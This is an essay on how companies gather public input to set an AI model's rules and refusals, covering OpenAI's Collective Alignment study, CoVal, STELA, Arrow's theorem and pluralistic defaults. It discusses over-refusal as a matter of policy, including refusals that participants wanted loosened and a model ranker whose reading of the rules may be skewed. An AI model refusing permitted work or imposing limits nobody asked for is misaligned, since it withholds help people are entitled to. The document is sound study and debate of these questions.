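For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular replies instead of general principles. About a third lived in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four replies to each, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover a range of opinions.

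The researchers then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Average agreement of 80% can hide serious disagreement about refusals. The average would be 80% even if agreement were 84% on nine-tenths of the comparisons and 44% on the rest. The subjects with the largest gaps are also ones where people often disagree about what a chatbot should refuse.

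OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the Ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, as the automated method had not, that participants wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

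OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. They weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the study couldn't measure. OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that users and businesses can't override. A software vendor's summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), gives the main decisions:

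| Subject | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted a clarification that the model may write it |
| More tailored political content | Rejected, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until after more research and product work |

Participants had supported both changes that OpenAI held back, and both would have made the model refuse less. The participants were one small group of English readers, but the result shows that public input needn't make models more cautious.

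### A model as interpreter of the rules

The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec. Developers train such models partly on human preferences, so the Ranker may have favoured the kinds of replies people like, whatever the Spec's wording. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the Ranker's interpretations.

Researchers could measure the problem by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, the text of the Spec would account for only two of the 80 percentage points. If agreement fell to 55%, the text would account for 25. They could also repeat the test with models from other companies, since AI judges often disagree about whether a reply follows the Spec.

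The automated proposals also depended on how the Ranker interpreted the Spec. If it misread a rule, the apparent gap between the rule and the public's views might be an error, and new wording might correct the misreading without changing what OpenAI's staff understood the rule to mean. OpenAI could have caught some of these errors by asking the participants about the final proposals, but it didn't.

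*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, makes the participants' reasons easier to inspect. In the original study, people had also rated criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable criteria, about 15,000 remained for 986 prompts.

Many of the criteria conflict. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. One criterion told the model to state a clear moral objection, and another told it to stay neutral and non-judgmental. To score a reply, the researchers give each criterion that it meets a weight:

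weight = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of +4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. But if eight people rate "give the dose range" +10 and the other eight rate it −10, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect, just as if all 16 had been indifferent to it.

A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. In a validation study with 982 people, the scores predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's. They matched the order of the group's average ranking about 75% of the time, but predicted which of two replies an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time.

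### Asking the people most affected

A majority may not know how a rule affects other people. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) therefore started their Google DeepMind project, *STELA*, with groups that have historically been marginalised in the United States. The researchers held eight online discussions with 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

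Experts on hateful speech listed themes relevant to each group, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. A model generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, explained their ratings and discussed the examples for 90 minutes with a moderator. The researchers turned the discussions into rules and had specialists on each community review them.

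Unlike a vote, a discussion can reveal why a reply is hurtful. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) give a philosophical argument for discussion in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that people in different social positions notice different problems, and that those on the margins sometimes see errors that insiders miss. Their example is primatology, where researchers long emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies, until more women entered the field and drew attention to the active role of females.

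This is a good reason to include such groups when looking for problems, but it doesn't show how many people share a concern. Nine Latino participants can't represent all Latino Americans, and Bergman and colleagues recognise that their groups are large and varied. The people a refusal affects most may not belong to a demographic group at all. For the MDMA question, a company would need to speak to people who use the drug, people in recovery and families who have lost someone to an overdose, and they might well disagree with one another.

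### No voting rule is perfectly fair

Once a company has heard from everyone, it still has to combine their views. Suppose it offers three options for the MDMA question, and three equally large groups of people rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Refuse | General safety advice | Dose range |
| Group 2 | General safety advice | Dose range | Refuse |
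| Group 3 | Dose range | Refuse | General safety advice |

The third group thinks general advice is the worst option because it gives users false confidence. Two-thirds of people prefer refusal to general advice, two-thirds prefer general advice to a dose range, and two-thirds prefer a dose range to refusal. Whichever option the company picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a flaw of majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

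- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Public input can still be useful, because Arrow's result shows only that no method works for every possible set of rankings, and many sets cause no problems. If people see the options as a scale from strict to permissive, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces a clear winner. Group 3 breaks this pattern because it prefers both extremes to the middle. Researchers could use the rankings OpenAI published to check how often such cycles occur in practice.

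Ratings avoid Arrow's theorem because they record how strongly people feel as well as the order of their preferences. But one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge about their own 1-to-100 scale. A company therefore has to choose between the flaws of rankings and those of ratings, and its choice can change what the model learns.

### Experts, companies and public authority

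Participants in OpenAI's exercise judged replies one conversation at a time. A message that urges one undecided voter to support a candidate may look harmless, but a campaign could have a model write a different message for each of a million voters. OpenAI argues that its participants had no reason to consider effects at that scale, which is a fair objection to adopting their preferences directly.

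The public's lack of knowledge about a risk is not a strong reason to leave the decision to the company, because people can learn about risks. OpenAI could describe the million-voter campaign to half of a new panel and compare the two halves' rankings. If support for tailored messages were much lower in the half that read about the campaign, the public would probably share the company's concern once it knew the facts. If support were about the same in both halves, the disagreement would be about values, and OpenAI would have to explain why its own should prevail.

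Experts also have blind spots. González Barman and colleagues point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped show that health was getting too much attention and matters such as social justice too little. A toxicologist can estimate how dangerous a dose of MDMA is, but that expertise doesn't determine how much weight to give an adult's freedom to take the risk.

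*Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses a different objection, that people's preferences are the wrong target. On this view, preferences are useful evidence, but an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role. Pharmacists, for instance, don't poll customers before deciding what to sell. But people disagree about a chatbot's role. Someone who sees it as a pharmacist will expect more refusals than someone who sees it as a librarian, and the company still needs a fair way to choose between these roles.

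Consultation can also make a company's decision look more democratic than it is. OpenAI says a key goal of the exercise was to make its rules more legitimate, but it selected the prompts, interpreted the results and made the final decisions. Bergman and colleagues warn that participation can be extractive, meaning that developers use communities to improve products that mainly benefit the developers.

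The exercise was still useful because OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can point to subjects on which it overruled the participants. Huang and colleagues were also careful not to present their constitution as the will of the American public. A company could give participants more power by committing in advance either to adopt any proposal with enough support or to publish its reasons for rejecting it. It could also let an outside body choose the questions, and it could show participants the final wording before approving it.

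### Contested speech and catastrophic risks

The case for public control is stronger for some refusals than for others. OpenAI's hard rules, which it lets nobody override, mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Its defaults cover matters such as tone and objectivity.

If a model wrongly writes an offensive satirical poem, people can criticise it and the company can change the rule. But if it gives someone a working recipe for a nerve agent, changing the rule afterwards won't help the victims, who may live in another country and never have had a vote on it. Offering versions of the model with different defaults wouldn't solve this, because an attacker could use the most permissive one. Specialists should therefore have the main say about which information is dangerous.

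The public still has a stake in how much useful help a model withholds to reduce that danger. Suppose experts estimate that a stricter biology filter would block 10,000 legitimate students for every attacker it stopped. They are in the best position to make that estimate, but whether the tradeoff is acceptable is partly a moral question. A company could put that question to a well-informed panel without revealing any dangerous details.

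Defaults could vary more for politics, sex and most questions about drugs. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. *Positive Alignment* describes a technical way to do this called Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to small models that represent particular communities. Developers can add a model for another community without retraining the general model.

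Setting the defaults by country would create new minorities. In a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality, a model that followed the local majority might refuse to answer a gay teenager's questions. It might also refuse to criticise a ruler whom people there can't safely criticise, and a survey might not reveal how many of them want the model to do so. Letting adults choose their own settings would protect such minorities better, if governments allowed it. But it wouldn't settle every dispute, because some people object to what a model tells others. For example, a parent who wants chatbots to refuse all questions about MDMA gains little from a setting that applies only to their own account.
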